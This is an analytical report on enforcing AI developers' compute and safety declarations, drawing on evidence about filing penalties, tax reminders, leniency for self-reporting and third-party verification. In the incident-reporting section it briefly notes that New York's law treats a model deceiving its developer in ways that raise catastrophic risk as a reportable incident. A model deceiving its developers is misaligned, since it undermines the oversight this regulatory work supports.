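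On 30 March 2026 the FDA wrote to about 2,200 companies and researchers who appeared to owe trial results. BioSpace's *FDA asks 2,200 drug developers to make trial results public* describes this as an extra chance to comply before any enforcement. According to Citeline's *The FDA and trial results*, 29.6% of the trials that the law probably covers are missing results. The true share is probably lower, because the FDA's criteria seem to have included some trials with permission to delay and some whose results were still under review.

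About 70% of clinical trials have results posted, under a law that has never led to a fine. A company that weighed only the expected fine against the cost of posting would have posted nothing, unless posting was free. The FDA has other sanctions. McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data* mentions public notices and the loss of federal grants. A drug company that will need the agency's approval for its next product also has a reason to stay on good terms with it. This motive is weaker for AI developers, since they don't need a regulator's approval to release a model.

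Detection isn't the FDA's main difficulty, since anyone can look up a registered trial and see that it has no results. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* explains that most of the 500,000-odd studies on the register fall outside the law, so officials do have to work out which trials it covers. But they evidently managed to draw up a list of 2,200 recipients, and they chose to send letters even though they had the legal power to impose penalties.

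It is hard to tell how well the letters work. The FDA has issued about one public notice for every 29 pre-notices, which could mean that most recipients posted their results after the first letter or that the FDA didn't pursue them. The FDA's table shows a response letter for six of the eight public notices, dated three and a half to ten months after the notice, which is slow for a process with a 30-day deadline.

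The 2026 letters could provide a much better test. If the share of trials without results falls well below 29.6% over the following year and the FDA still fines nobody, reminders alone will have brought in many of the missing results. Hogan Lovells' *FDA signals heightened enforcement focus on ClinicalTrials.gov compliance* describes past enforcement as sporadic but says the agency may now be more willing to act. If so, it would be hard to separate the effect of the reminders from that of the new threat of enforcement.

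### Company accounts: small fines that follow automatically

Every British limited company has to file annual accounts with Companies House, the public registry. In 1989–90 the registry could send letters and prosecute directors, a fairly severe sanction. Even so, it received only 53% of private companies' accounts and 54% of public companies' accounts by the due date that year, according to Hansard (1990), the official record of Parliament.

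In July 1992 the government added an automatic fine for any company whose accounts arrive late. The amounts went up in February 2009.

| How late the accounts arrive | Private company, 1992 scale | Private company, since 2009 | Public company, since 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 month | £100 | £150 | £750 |
| 1 to 3 months | £100 | £375 | £1,500 |
| 3 to 6 months | £250 | £750 | £3,000 |
| 6 to 12 months | £500 | £1,500 | £7,500 |
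| More than 12 months | £1,000 | £1,500 | £7,500 |

Since 2009 the fine has also doubled for a company that files late two years running. Officials can't cancel a penalty, and they can decline to collect one only in exceptional circumstances. In 2025–26 they waived 3.4% of penalties by value, according to Companies House's *Annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026).

On-time filing by companies appears to have risen from 53% to about 90% after the UK government introduced a fine that started at £100. Clatworthy and Peel (2016), in *The Timeliness of UK Private Company Financial Reporting*, studied 31,147 private companies around the time of the 2009 changes and found that about 10% filed late.

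The penalties can't explain all of the improvement. Clatworthy and Peel left out companies that belonged to a group or published only a balance sheet, so their sample may have been more punctual than average. Computers also made accounts easier to prepare during those two decades. And the improvement began before the fines did. Hansard's *Companies House* gives the number of companies with overdue documents each June from 1988 to 1992, and that number fell in the final year, just before the penalties started. Some companies may have been catching up because they knew the fines were coming, which would be a kind of deterrence.

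Still, the penalties probably helped a lot. Late companies faced the threat of prosecution both before and after 1992, but after 1992 they were also almost certain to be charged a penalty.

The improvement was mainly in timeliness. Just before the penalties began, over 91% of active companies had sent in the latest accounts they owed, according to Hansard (1992), even though only about half of accounts had been arriving on time. Most late accounts were eventually filed, so the share of companies filing could not rise much. The British figures are therefore good evidence that automatic fines make slow companies file sooner, but they offer little evidence that fines bring in companies that would otherwise never file.

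The design is rather weak against companies that never file. Companies House bases the penalty on when the accounts arrive, and since 2009 it has stopped rising after six months. A company that is seven months late therefore has no financial reason to hurry, and it is billed only once it files. If a company still doesn't file, the registry has to resort to prosecution. Macfarlanes' *Companies House is ramping up prosecutions for late accounts* reports that up to 2,670 directors were prosecuted in the most recent year, and notes that directors can be liable even if they didn't know the accounts were late.

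The effect of the 2009 increase is harder to isolate, because the government shortened the filing period from ten months to nine at about the same time. Clatworthy and Peel found that accounts arrived about a week sooner on average, but the proportion of companies filing late rose by 46%. The larger fines did not prevent this rise, although it might have been even greater without them. Many private companies are small and face no scrutiny from stock market investors, so they may have struggled to meet the shorter deadline.

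Outside readers also seem to matter as much as fines. Companies that chose to be audited, or whose accounts showed other signs of being written for investors, were 28% to 29% less likely to file late than comparable companies facing the same penalties.

Doubling the fine for a second offence has had no obvious effect. Shortly before the change, CMS reported that over a quarter of late companies had also been late the year before. In 2025–26 Companies House charged the double rate on 73,374 of 303,412 penalties, or 24%. The two figures may not be strictly comparable, but a strong deterrent should have produced a larger fall after 17 years.

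The overall rate of lateness has barely changed recently. Companies House's *How to avoid a late filing penalty* (2018) gives 218,884 penalties for 2017–18, and Company Watch's *Trend* (2024) puts the register at 3.76 million companies at the time. That is 5.8 penalties per 100 companies, compared with 5.5 in 2025–26. Not every registered company owes accounts in a given year, so the true rate of lateness is higher. The penalty amounts have not changed since 2009, so inflation has reduced their value.

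Automatic penalties also don't always get paid. In 2025–26 Companies House charged about £156 million, collected £93 million in cash and wrote off £107 million, much of it from earlier years. Some of the companies had dissolved, and debt collectors had run out of ways to collect from others. An AI regulator would have little trouble collecting from a developer that owns billions of dollars' worth of chips.

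### What a clearer letter did in Belgium

In the British figures, the effect of fines can't be separated from that of other changes. De Neve and colleagues (*Journal of Political Economy*, 2021) could isolate the effect for tax returns because the Belgian tax authority let them randomise the letters it sent.

One of the experiments involved 148,925 people who had missed the deadline for their 2015 income tax return. Some received the usual two-page reminder, and others received a one-page version that displayed the new deadline prominently. A third group received the one-page version with an added warning about the penalties for not filing. Everybody faced the same penalties, so the warning changed only people's awareness of them.

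About a third of the late filers who got the old letter filed within 21 days, after which the tax authority began estimating bills for those who hadn't. The simpler letter raised that share by 2.6 percentage points, and adding the warning raised it by another 2.8. Together, the two changes made people 17% more likely to file in time. The trial randomly assigned letters to nearly 150,000 people, so there is little doubt that both effects are real. But even among those who got the simpler letter with the warning, most did not file within 21 days.

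The researchers ran similar experiments on tax payments. For people who had already missed the payment deadline, the simpler reminder raised prompt payment by 10 points and the warning added only 1.2. De Neve and colleagues note that the old payment reminder had made the instructions people needed hard to find, so there was more to gain from rewriting it. Among 1.2 million people receiving an ordinary tax bill, most of whom would have paid on time anyway, the simpler letter and the warning added half a point each.

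Letters that appealed to duty, by mentioning the public services that taxes pay for or how many other people pay on time, had no effect on people with ordinary bills. Late payers who received them were 0.7 percentage points less likely to pay promptly than those who got the plain simplified letter.

The clearer payment reminder's 10-point lead after two weeks shrank to one point after six months, because officials chased everyone who still owed money and the people with the old letter caught up. The clearer letter still saved officials a lot of chasing, and De Neve and colleagues estimate that it was six times as cost-effective as ordinary enforcement. People who received it were less likely to be late the following year, which suggests a small change in habits, but the effect was no longer clear a year after that.

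How much of this applies to AI developers depends on why they would fail to file. A clearer letter helps people who were confused or had forgotten. Large developers employ lawyers to track deadlines, so a better reminder would probably make less difference to them. But the compute rules are complicated enough to confuse lawyers too, and a form with separate fields for pre-training, post-training and unpublished synthetic data could prevent some gaps in filings that no fine would prevent.

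Another part of the Belgian system may be more useful for AI. When someone doesn't file, the tax authority estimates their income and bills them on that basis, so they still have to pay. The European Commission can do something similar by designating a model as posing systemic risk when nobody has notified it. In the deterrence calculation, this removes most of the $2 million the developer hoped to save. The fine then has to outweigh only the benefit of delay, which is much smaller.

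### Can a small fine make lateness worse?

The best-known evidence against small fines comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), which studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Parents were supposed to collect their children by four o'clock, and a teacher had to stay behind when they didn't. Research assistants first counted late arrivals for four weeks. Six centres, picked at random, then began fining parents 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for arriving ten or more minutes late, and dropped the fine after 12 weeks.

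Day-care centres that began fining parents for collecting their children late went from an average of eight late arrivals a week to about 16, whereas the deterrence model predicts a fall. The other four centres, which had no fine, stayed at nine or ten. Late arrivals at the first group didn't come back down when the fine ended.

Gneezy and Rustichini attribute the result to what parents learned from the fine, which differs a little from the common summary that parents treated it as the price of extra childcare. The parents' contract did not mention lateness, so a parent who was often late didn't know what might happen and might have feared losing the place. Parents learned from the fine that the worst consequence was 10 shekels. This would explain why lateness rose gradually over several weeks, as parents tested the limits, and why it stayed high after the fine was removed, since they still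 knew the centre was lenient.

A commenter on the blog post *Freakonomics asks why is there so much fraud in academia* (2024) questions the study because numbers varied a lot between centres and four weeks is a short baseline. One centre recorded 10, 3, 14 and 9 late arrivals in those weeks. However, noise is unlikely to explain the result. The six centres with fines had the six largest increases among the ten centres, and if the fine had no effect, chance would produce that pattern only once in 210 times.

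A bigger worry is whether the original day-care data were accurate. *Revenge of the Game Theorist* quotes the economist Ariel Rubinstein, who looked into how the researchers had gathered the data. He found that nobody had checked the research assistants' records, and he was not allowed to talk to the teachers. Gneezy and Rustichini then repeated the study at ten centres whose managers agreed to take his calls. Their 2005 note, *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, reports the same pattern, with the biggest increases in lateness among families who were already often late. That is reassuring, but the same two researchers ran both studies, and the second is only a short note.

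Even if the results are right, they apply to a narrow range of fines. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a very large fine would have kept parents punctual. British penalties for late accounts also started small, and filing became more punctual after they were introduced. Unlike the parents' fine, these penalties grow the longer a company waits, and companies could still be prosecuted, so a late company couldn't conclude that £100 was the worst that could happen.

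If a law's only stated consequence for not registering is a penalty of $1,000 a day, a developer may reasonably treat it as a fee. If the law also makes clear that the state can go to court to stop an unregistered company from operating, the same penalty looks like a first step towards being shut down. New York has so far left this vague. The vagueness may help for a while, as it did in the day-care centres before the fine, but only until the first company fails to register and faces little consequence.

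### What carries over to a few very rich developers?

For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, a year of New York's daily penalty would equal about 19 minutes of revenue, and the EU's maximum fine would equal 11 days of revenue. The table uses the simple version of the calculation to show how likely the developer must think a penalty is before filing becomes cheaper than not filing. It includes the daily penalty in the federal FRONTIER Act bill for comparison.

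| Penalty for a year without filing | Amount | Share of revenue | Chance needed if filing costs $20,000 | Chance needed if filing costs $2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, $1,000 a day | $365,000 | 0.004% | 5.5% | Never enough |
| FRONTIER Act bill, $10,000 a day | $3.65 million | 0.04% | 0.5% | 55% |
| EU maximum, 3% of turnover | $300 million | 3% | 0.007% | 0.7% |

Whether companies file depends as much on the cost of filing as on the size of the penalty. New York's disclosure statement must include names, addresses and owners, which might well take no more than $20,000 of staff time to compile. If that were the whole cost, New York's penalty of $1,000 a day would be plenty. But a company that files also reveals to the state that it owes safety frameworks and incident reports, and a developer hoping to escape those duties would save far more than $20,000. The best-known developers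 can't hope to escape them, because everyone already knows who they are. The penalty is therefore probably large enough for them but too small for a less visible company that has only just crossed the thresholds.

The maximum fine in the EU is so large that even a remote chance of paying it would justify filing, but no developer should expect the maximum for a late form. If the Commission charged this developer 1% of it, or $3 million, the chance of paying would have to exceed 67% to outweigh a $2 million filing cost. If the Commission never fines anyone, its power to fine may end up like the FDA's, with most developers complying for other reasons and a large minority not filing.

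The Commission could avoid this by imposing a modest fine early. There are perhaps 15 or 20 large developers in the world, and each would hear about the fine within a day and revise its estimate of the chance of being fined. A £150 penalty on one British company among millions has no such effect on the others, which is why Companies House needs to issue 300,000 a year. But a regulator that oversees so few companies also has to work with them on everything else, and officials may hesitate to spoil the relationship over paperwork. Automatic penalties help because nobody has to decide to impose them.

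Penalties can be automatic only where the regulator and the filer both know the due date. Companies House can use any company's financial year to work out when its accounts are due. The EU's two-week deadline can run from a date that only the developer knows, so officials would have to investigate before they could impose a penalty. Automatic penalties would suit a quarterly return, which has a fixed due date, and a final compute total due 30 days after training ends, provided the developer has reported the end date.

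The penalty would also have to grow with the company's revenue. A charge of 0.001% of annual revenue per day of delay would be $5,000 a day for a company at New York's $500 million revenue threshold and $100,000 a day for the developer with $10 billion in revenue. After a year, the larger company would owe $36.5 million, so a 5.5% chance of having to pay would be enough to outweigh a $2 million filing cost. A filing two days late would still cost it only $200,000, which officials could charge without anyone accusing them of trying to ruin the company.

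## When do penalties make filings less informative, and when does leniency help?

Fines can increase the number of filings yet leave a regulator less informed. Economists have studied this mostly in money-laundering law, which requires banks to report suspicious payments to the authorities. Governments fine banks for failing to report real cases but not for reporting innocent customers.

### Why banks report too much

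*A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) contains the first formal model of the problem. A bank handles a payment that may be laundering. It can pay to check the payment, which gives it a signal that is usually right, and it then decides whether to file a report. The government investigates some reported and some unreported payments, and it fines the bank if it proves laundering that the bank didn't report.

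Suppose 20 of every 1,000 payments are money laundering and the bank's checks are right 90% of the time. The checks flag 18 of the 20, but also 98 of the 980 legal payments. If the bank reports only the flagged payments, 15.5% of its 116 reports are real cases, compared with 2% if it reports all 1,000 payments, which is no better than picking payments at random.

Whether the bank reports everything depends on the fine. Two of the 884 unflagged payments are laundering. If the government has a 10% chance of discovering unreported laundering by itself, each unflagged payment has about a 1 in 4,400 chance of leading to a fine. If filing a report costs $100, the bank saves money by reporting unflagged payments too once the fine exceeds about $442,000. If checking a payment costs $5, a fine below about $9,000 is too small to make checking worthwhile.

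| Fine for a missed case | What the bank does | Reports per 1,000 payments | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about $9,000 | Doesn't check or report | 0 | None filed |
| About $9,000 to $442,000 | Reports flagged payments | 116 | 15.5% |
| Above about $442,000 | Reports every payment | 1,000 | 2% |

The government learns equally little in the first and last rows, but in the last row the bank has also paid for all the checks and reports. As the fine increases, prosecutions in the model therefore rise at first and then fall back to their starting level.

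The model also implies that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. More harm justifies more investigation, which by itself makes the bank more worried about missing a case. If the government raises its chance of discovering unreported laundering from 10% to 20%, the bank starts reporting everything at a fine of about $221,000. But legislators tend to raise fines and investigation budgets together.

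Takáts suggests lower fines, a temporary guarantee against fines for banks that report well, or a fee for each report. In the example, a $100 fee would double the cost of reporting, so the bank would still report selectively at fines up to about $884,000.

This result depends largely on two assumptions. The first is that the bank can't tell the government how suspicious a payment looked, so it can only report the payment or not. The second is that nobody can reconstruct afterwards what the bank knew, so the government can't punish it for reporting payments that the bank thought were innocent.

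### What happened to suspicious-activity reports

The US evidence fits the model but doesn't prove it. In 2002, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that receives the reports, issued $0.1 million in fines for failing to report. In 2004, it issued $35 million. According to Takáts, the number of reports that banks and similar institutions filed each year grew by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Federal money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. FinCEN complained in 2005 that banks were filing reports to protect themselves, whether or not the conduct was suspicious.

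The timing fits only loosely. Prosecutions peaked three years before FinCEN's first such fine, although a broader measure of money-laundering fines had risen sixfold between 1996 and 2001. Prosecutors may also have had other priorities after the attacks of September 2001. Takáts accepts that the evidence is scattered.

US financial institutions filed 4.8 million suspicious-activity reports in fiscal year 2025, up from 4.3 million three years earlier, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). About one in ten of the criminal investigations that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) opened that year started from one of these reports. *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* (Anthony, 2026) estimates that this amounts to about 275 investigations. It was written for the Cato Institute, a think tank that opposes the reporting law. That would be roughly one investigation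 for every 17,000 reports, but the number of investigations is an estimate from earlier years and leaves out the FBI and every other agency.

It also leaves out that investigators mostly use the reports to look up names they already have. In 88.6% of the cases the IRS opened, the main suspect already appeared in at least one filing under the bank-secrecy law. Too many reports therefore interfere more with spotting new suspects than with looking up known ones.

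Researchers disagree about how enforcement affected banks' reporting in Italy. In *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) studied 736 banks in 2012 and 2013, of which supervisors inspected 325. They compared inspected banks with similar uninspected ones and found that inspections led to about 18% more reports, including reports of high-risk payments. The increase came mainly where supervisors followed up with action, from a reprimand to a fine. The later journal version, *Anti-money-laundering oversight and banks' reporting of suspicious transactions* (2024), adds that some of the extra reports were useful to investigators.

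The unadjusted averages are a little less encouraging. Among inspected banks, the number of reports that the authorities rated high-risk rose from 12 a quarter to 19, but their share of all reports fell from about 55% to 47%, so officials also had to read more poor reports to find the useful ones.

dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022), in *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?*, reach a gloomier conclusion for 2009 to 2012, when Italy began asking banks to use more of their own judgement. They conclude that bankers probably reported too many innocent payments. But they infer the mistakes from a model and regional data, while Gara and colleagues had the authorities' own rating of each report. The two findings are also compatible, because banks could have been reporting too much overall while inspections made individual banks better at it. An inspector can see how a bank reaches its decisions,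 which a fine for a missed case doesn't require anyone to look at.

### A few dozen AI developers

Over-reporting is unlikely to be a problem for compute declarations. Besides reporting transactions they judge suspicious, banks must report every cash transaction above $10,000. Takáts treats the $10,000 rule as an ordinary disclosure rule because anyone can check later whether a bank complied. A FLOP threshold is much closer to that rule than to a judgement about suspicion. Developers also have a good reason not to notify the European Commission unnecessarily, since notification brings safety duties. And so few models exceed 10^25 FLOP that officials could read every filing even if cautious developers doubled the number.

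Incident reports are more prone to over-reporting. Under New York's law, as Davis Wright Tremaine describe it, most kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, which a developer would easily recognise. But the definition also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. A company running millions of automated tasks could find many borderline cases. With a penalty of up to $1 million for a first failure to report, its lawyers might well advise reporting them all.

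For a regulator with so few filers, the likelier problem is that each filing will bury useful information in unnecessary text. Takáts cites research showing that the average annual report of a Fortune 500 company grew from 16 pages in 1950 to 126 in 2000, and suggests that fear of liability may be part of the reason. Businesses also became more complicated in those 50 years, so the growth is only weak evidence that liability makes filings longer.

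Punishing mistakes can increase hedging. New York penalizes inaccurate information as well as failure to report, which gives developers a reason not to report innocent events but also to avoid saying anything definite. A developer might report 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP and attach 40 pages on why the figure could be wrong. The regulator could prevent most of this by using a short form and promising not to fine developers for honest estimates within the permitted margin. Unlike the bank in the model, a developer can say how sure it is, and an official can call to ask.

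### What a company should pay for owning up

A company that has missed a filing may stay quiet because it fears the fine. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, concluded that a regulator should charge a company that reports its own breach the expected penalty for staying silent, or slightly less.

If the fine is $10 million and the chance of getting caught is 20%, a company that stays silent will pay $2 million on average, so it should accept a charge of $1.99 million for coming forward. This large discount hardly weakens deterrence, because a company considering breaking the rule still expects to lose about $2 million whether it comes forward or stays silent.

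The regulator gains because it doesn't have to investigate developers that confess. Suppose it oversees 20 developers, four of which have broken the rule, and has a 20% chance of examining each one, at $500,000 per examination. It would expect to carry out four examinations. If the four offenders confess, 16 developers remain, so it expects to carry out 3.2 examinations and saves $400,000 on average. It has to keep examining the others at the same rate, because the risk of being examined is what leads offenders to confess.

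The result needs several assumptions:

- **The company knows that it broke the rule.** A developer that has miscounted its synthetic data may honestly believe it is below the threshold, and no discount will make it confess.
- **It has a realistic idea of its chance of getting caught.** A little-known developer that puts the chance at 5% expects to lose only $500,000, so it would turn down a charge of $1.99 million.
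- **Processing a confession is cheap.** In the example, the regulator saves $100,000 in examination costs per confession, but it must process every confession instead of only the one in five it would have caught. The scheme saves money only if processing costs less than $125,000 each.
- **Examinations reveal the truth.** Kaplow and Shavell show that the result survives if they sometimes don't. Self-reporting then becomes more valuable, because the regulator would otherwise need more examinations to deter the same number of breaches.

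A company that dislikes risk would pay somewhat more than $2 million to avoid a 20% chance of losing $10 million.

The charge for confessing has to be lower when the breach is a missing filing, because the company must file in order to confess. The previous section put the cost of filing and the duties that follow at $2 million. A company that stays silent has a 20% chance of paying the $10 million fine and then having to file anyway, which costs $2.4 million on average. Filing late costs $2 million plus the charge, so confessing is cheaper only if the charge is below $400,000. A regulator that applied the simple formula would set the charge at $2 million, about five times too high, and silence would still be cheaper.

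### Leniency in practice

Several US agencies already offer such discounts. The Labor Department charges employers much less for a late annual pension plan return if they file before it writes to them about it. The antitrust agencies usually don't seek a penalty the first time a company inadvertently fails to report a merger, provided it files promptly after discovering the mistake and explains how it happened.

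The Environmental Protection Agency waives or reduces the punitive part of a fine for companies that find, disclose and correct their own violations, but it can still recover whatever they saved by breaking the rule. A compute regulator would want something close to this, since a developer that filed late to avoid questions before a launch shouldn't keep the benefit.

Michael Toffel and Jodi Short studied companies that used the agency's policy. They found that regulators later inspected these companies less often and that the companies' compliance improved. Leniency therefore doesn't seem to have sheltered careless polluters. But the companies chose to disclose, and their managers may already have decided to improve compliance. The improvement is better evidence that regulators can trust companies that self-report than that reduced penalties changed how those companies behave. The study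 also concerns pollution violations, which take more to fix than submitting a form.

Kaplow and Shavell thought most discounts for admitting a breach were too small. They observed that these discounts are often modest even when the chance of punishment is well below 100%. Under their rule, a 20% chance of punishment would mean an 80% discount.

### Does leniency reward delay?

One objection to leniency is that a developer can skip the deadline, wait to see whether anyone notices, and confess only when an investigation looks likely. Feess and Walzl's *Heterogeneity and Optimal Self-Reporting* models offenders who, after the offence, learn more about their chance of getting caught, which gives them a reason to wait. In the simplest version of their model, the more these chances differ between offenders, the smaller the penalty discount for self-reporting should be.

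Kaplow and Shavell reply that the discount should shrink as evidence builds. If the chance of getting caught rises from 20% to 90% once officials start asking questions, the penalty for self-reporting a violation that carries a $10 million fine should rise from just under $2 million to just under $9 million. A developer then gains nothing by waiting for the regulator's letter. The regulator can't observe the chance of detection in each case, but it knows when it first wrote to the developer, so it can end the discount on that date, as the Labor Department does.

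Before the letter, a daily charge gives a developer a reason to file this week instead of next month, which a flat charge does not. If a company with $10 billion in revenue came forward unprompted and paid $25,000 a day, a quarter of the $100,000 suggested earlier, filing ten days late would cost it $250,000, which is below the $400,000 limit in the example. The charge would pass that limit on day 17, and from then on it would be cheaper not to file.

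The regulator therefore has to cap the late charge for developers that come forward voluntarily. Once a developer reaches the cap, its only financial reason to hurry is the risk of a letter from the regulator. No penalty schedule removes this problem completely. A filing that arrives two months late is much more useful than one that never arrives, so it seems better to set the cap low and focus on sending letters quickly. A company that repeatedly comes forward late should lose the discount, because otherwise it could treat the reduced charge as the normal price of filing late.

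### Four faults and their sanctions

A developer can fail to file, file late, leave items blank or give false information. The table compares the penalties for each fault under the EU's AI Act and under the disclosure statement rules in New York and in the FRONTIER Act bill.

| Fault | EU AI Act | New York statement | FRONTIER Act bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filing | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1,000 a day | $10,000 a day |
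| Late filing | Same maximum, with the length of delay taken into account | $1,000 a day until filed | $10,000 a day while operating without one |
| Missing items | Same maximum for an incomplete answer to a formal request; less clear for a notification | Not named separately | Not named separately |
| False information | Same maximum for an answer to a formal request | $1,000 a day until corrected | $10,000 a day |

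None of the three sets a higher maximum penalty for lying than for failing to report. Mondaq confirms that the EU's limit is the same whether a developer ignores a formal request or answers it misleadingly. This is a weakness, because a false figure is usually harder to detect than a missing form. Suppose officials have a 50% chance of noticing that a well-known developer hasn't filed, but only a 10% chance of noticing that its compute figure is false. If the fine is $15 million for both, a developer would pay $7.5 million on average for not filing and $1.5 million for filing a false figure. A developer determined to hide its total would therefore file a false one. The fine for lying would have to be $75 million to make the average fines equal.

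The European Commission can correct for this itself with large companies by fining a missing notification lightly and a false one heavily, because its fines can reach 3% of turnover, or $300 million for a company with a turnover of $10 billion. New York cannot do the same within its limit of $1,000 a day, although its separate penalties of $1 million and $3 million for inaccurate reports might apply to some false statements.

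Under one EU procedure, which covers certain AI systems but not general-purpose models, the AI Office can send a company a simple request for information. The company may ignore the request without penalty, but if it replies, the Commission can fine it for an incorrect or misleading answer. This suits an informal inquiry but would be a poor way to collect declarations that every developer must file.

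A single daily charge is probably enough for late filings, missing filings and blank items, because the regulator can treat a blank item as information that is late. The regulator should first give the developer a short period to fill the gap, such as the 14 days in the US Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, and charge only for items that matter, such as the compute figure. A developer that doesn't yet know its final compute total should be able to say so and give a date for reporting it, or it will be tempted to make up a figure.

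A developer that never files owes the same charge until officials find it. It then loses the discount and can face a much larger fine. A developer therefore has a reason to file at every stage, even after missing the deadline.

False information needs its own penalty, and the regulator has to distinguish deliberate lies from mistakes. If the developer that misread its chips' specification sheet notices the error and sends a correction, the regulator should thank it and impose no fine, because officials might never have found the mistake. If the developer had known the true figure all along, a large fine would be justified.

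The AI laws contain few provisions on corrections. New York lets a developer amend an incident report when it learns more, but none of the laws in the table appears to reduce the penalty for a developer that admits it missed a filing. South Korea is lenient by default, because a developer can submit missing safety results without a fine until it disobeys an order. The developer therefore has no financial reason to submit them before it receives an order.

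## How can a regulator find out that a declaration is missing or incomplete?

A regulator can fine, remind or forgive a developer only if it knows that a filing is missing. The declarations it has received don't show this, because a company that never files doesn't appear in them. Tax authorities have the same problem. They rely heavily on reports about taxpayers from third parties, such as employers reporting wages and banks reporting interest.

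### What third-party reports achieve in tax

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, analysed an experiment on more than 40,000 income tax filers in Denmark. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and deliberately did not audit the rest. The following year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves.

The auditors found almost no evasion on income that third parties had reported, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer had reported. Past audits and threatening letters made people declare more self-reported income, but had no effect on income reported by third parties.

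People were not randomly assigned wages or business income, so the two groups may differ in other ways. But auditors can miss cash that left no record, so the true gap between the two kinds of income is probably larger than the measured gap.

Everybody in the Danish sample had filed, so that experiment is mainly evidence about accuracy. A Costa Rican experiment is more relevant to missing declarations. *Casting a Wider Tax Net* (Brockmeyer, Hernandez and colleagues, 2018) covers 49,757 firms that were two months late with their 2014 income tax returns. The tax authority had third-party reports on 12,515 of them, from other firms, state bodies or card companies, and none on the other 37,242.

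Within each group, firms were randomly assigned to receive no email or one of two versions. In both versions, the tax authority warned that non-filers could face an audit, temporary closure or publication of their names. The table shows the share of firms that had filed 15 weeks later.

| Firms | No email | Standard email | Email with more about third-party data |
|---|---|---|---|
| With third-party reports | 11.5% | 32.5% | 34.2% |
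| Without third-party reports | 3.9% | About 19% | About 19% |

Most of the rise from 11.5% to 32.5% probably came from firms hearing from the tax authority and believing its threats, so the rise doesn't measure what third-party data adds. Firms without third-party reports got a standard email that didn't mention third parties, and their filing rate still rose by 15 points. The standard email to firms with reports already mentioned that the tax authority had such data, and the longer version only added examples, such as a customer's name and the amount it had paid. Those examples added 1.7 percentage points to the filing rate, a difference that is statistically significant only at the 10% level.

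Third-party reports seem to have been more useful for deciding whom to contact. The firms in the experiment had all registered for tax, so officials already had their names. Among firms that never registered and that officials know about only from third-party reports, more than 60% don't file. An AI regulator without a register of developers has a similar problem because it can't send a reminder to a company it doesn't know about.

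The tax authority gave examples instead of totals so that firms couldn't work out how much it knew. AI regulators should probably do the same. Suppose a developer trained a model on two rented clusters and officials know about one. If they quote the number of operations run on that cluster, the developer can declare exactly that amount. If they mention only that it rented chips in March, the developer has to guess what else they know.

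*Casting a Wider Tax Net* (Brockmeyer, Smith and colleagues, 2019), the published version, reports that the effect lasted two years. The emails also led firms to send 800 extra reports about their customers and suppliers, and about 30% of these concerned firms that weren't filing or were under-reporting their sales. Compute declarations could produce the same kind of lead if developers had to state where the training took place. The regulator could then check whether the owner of that data centre had reported the developer as a customer.

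Third-party reporting works only if the third parties comply too. In Costa Rica, card companies and state bodies nearly always send their reports, but ordinary firms often don't. Large cloud companies are more like the card companies, because there are few of them and they already record each customer's use for billing.

### Who could report on a developer?

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on developers' own compute figures, and that none has set up an independent technical way to check those figures or to find undisclosed training runs. Several kinds of company could help regulators with this.

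| Source | What it can see | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Customer, type of chip, chip-hours, networking, power draw | What the customer computed, or what it did elsewhere |
| Data-centre landlord | Tenant, space and electricity supplied | Often the tenant's chips and how it uses them |
| Chip seller | First buyer, number of chips, date | Resale and use |
| Electricity supplier | Size and steadiness of the load | Whether the load is AI at all |

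Cloud billing records are the most promising source of evidence. The 20,000-chip run in the running example takes 43.2 million chip-hours (20,000 chips × 90 days × 24 hours). At the chips' theoretical peak, this would be 1.6 × 10^26 operations. The run passes the EU's 10^25 threshold if the chips average more than about 6% of that peak, which a serious training run would easily exceed. It would pass the 10^26 threshold in US state laws only above 64%, which is unlikely. An official with the bill could therefore be fairly sure which filings a training run of this size requires, without knowing anything about the model.

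The bill doesn't show utilisation, so it is much less useful for checking the exact total, but it can still expose a large mistake. If the developer misread its specification sheet and declared 3.1 × 10^25, that figure would imply that its chips ran at only 20% of their peak, and an official could ask why.

A bill also doesn't show whether the customer was training a model or answering users' questions. According to Ansari, software that looks at power use, network traffic and chip activity has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. Suppose a cloud company runs 1,000 large jobs, 50 of which are training runs, and the software correctly classifies 95% of each kind. It would flag about 48 of the training runs and about 48 of the 950 other jobs, so about half the flagged jobs would not be training runs. That is accurate enough for deciding which customers to call,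 but not for issuing a fine. Nobody has systematically tested the software on customers who disguise their work.

A developer can also spread its work over several cloud companies. Under one proposal that Ansari describes, each company would count a customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of the regulatory threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. With a warning at half the EU threshold, the 20,000-chip developer would have to split its run among 13 companies to avoid a warning, which is hardly practical. A developer planning a run of 1.2 × 10^25 operations would need only three. The regulator could detect such splitting by having every provider report smaller amounts of use and adding them up.

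Companies that own their chips are harder to check. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects frontier training to be limited to the largest technology companies and developers in "compute partnerships" with them. The cloud provider may then be the developer itself, or a partner with a financial stake in the developer's success. A bank has no such reason to protect a customer who hides interest income. A partner's report is still useful, because the partner would have to falsify its own records to cover for the developer, but it is less independent than the Danish reports.

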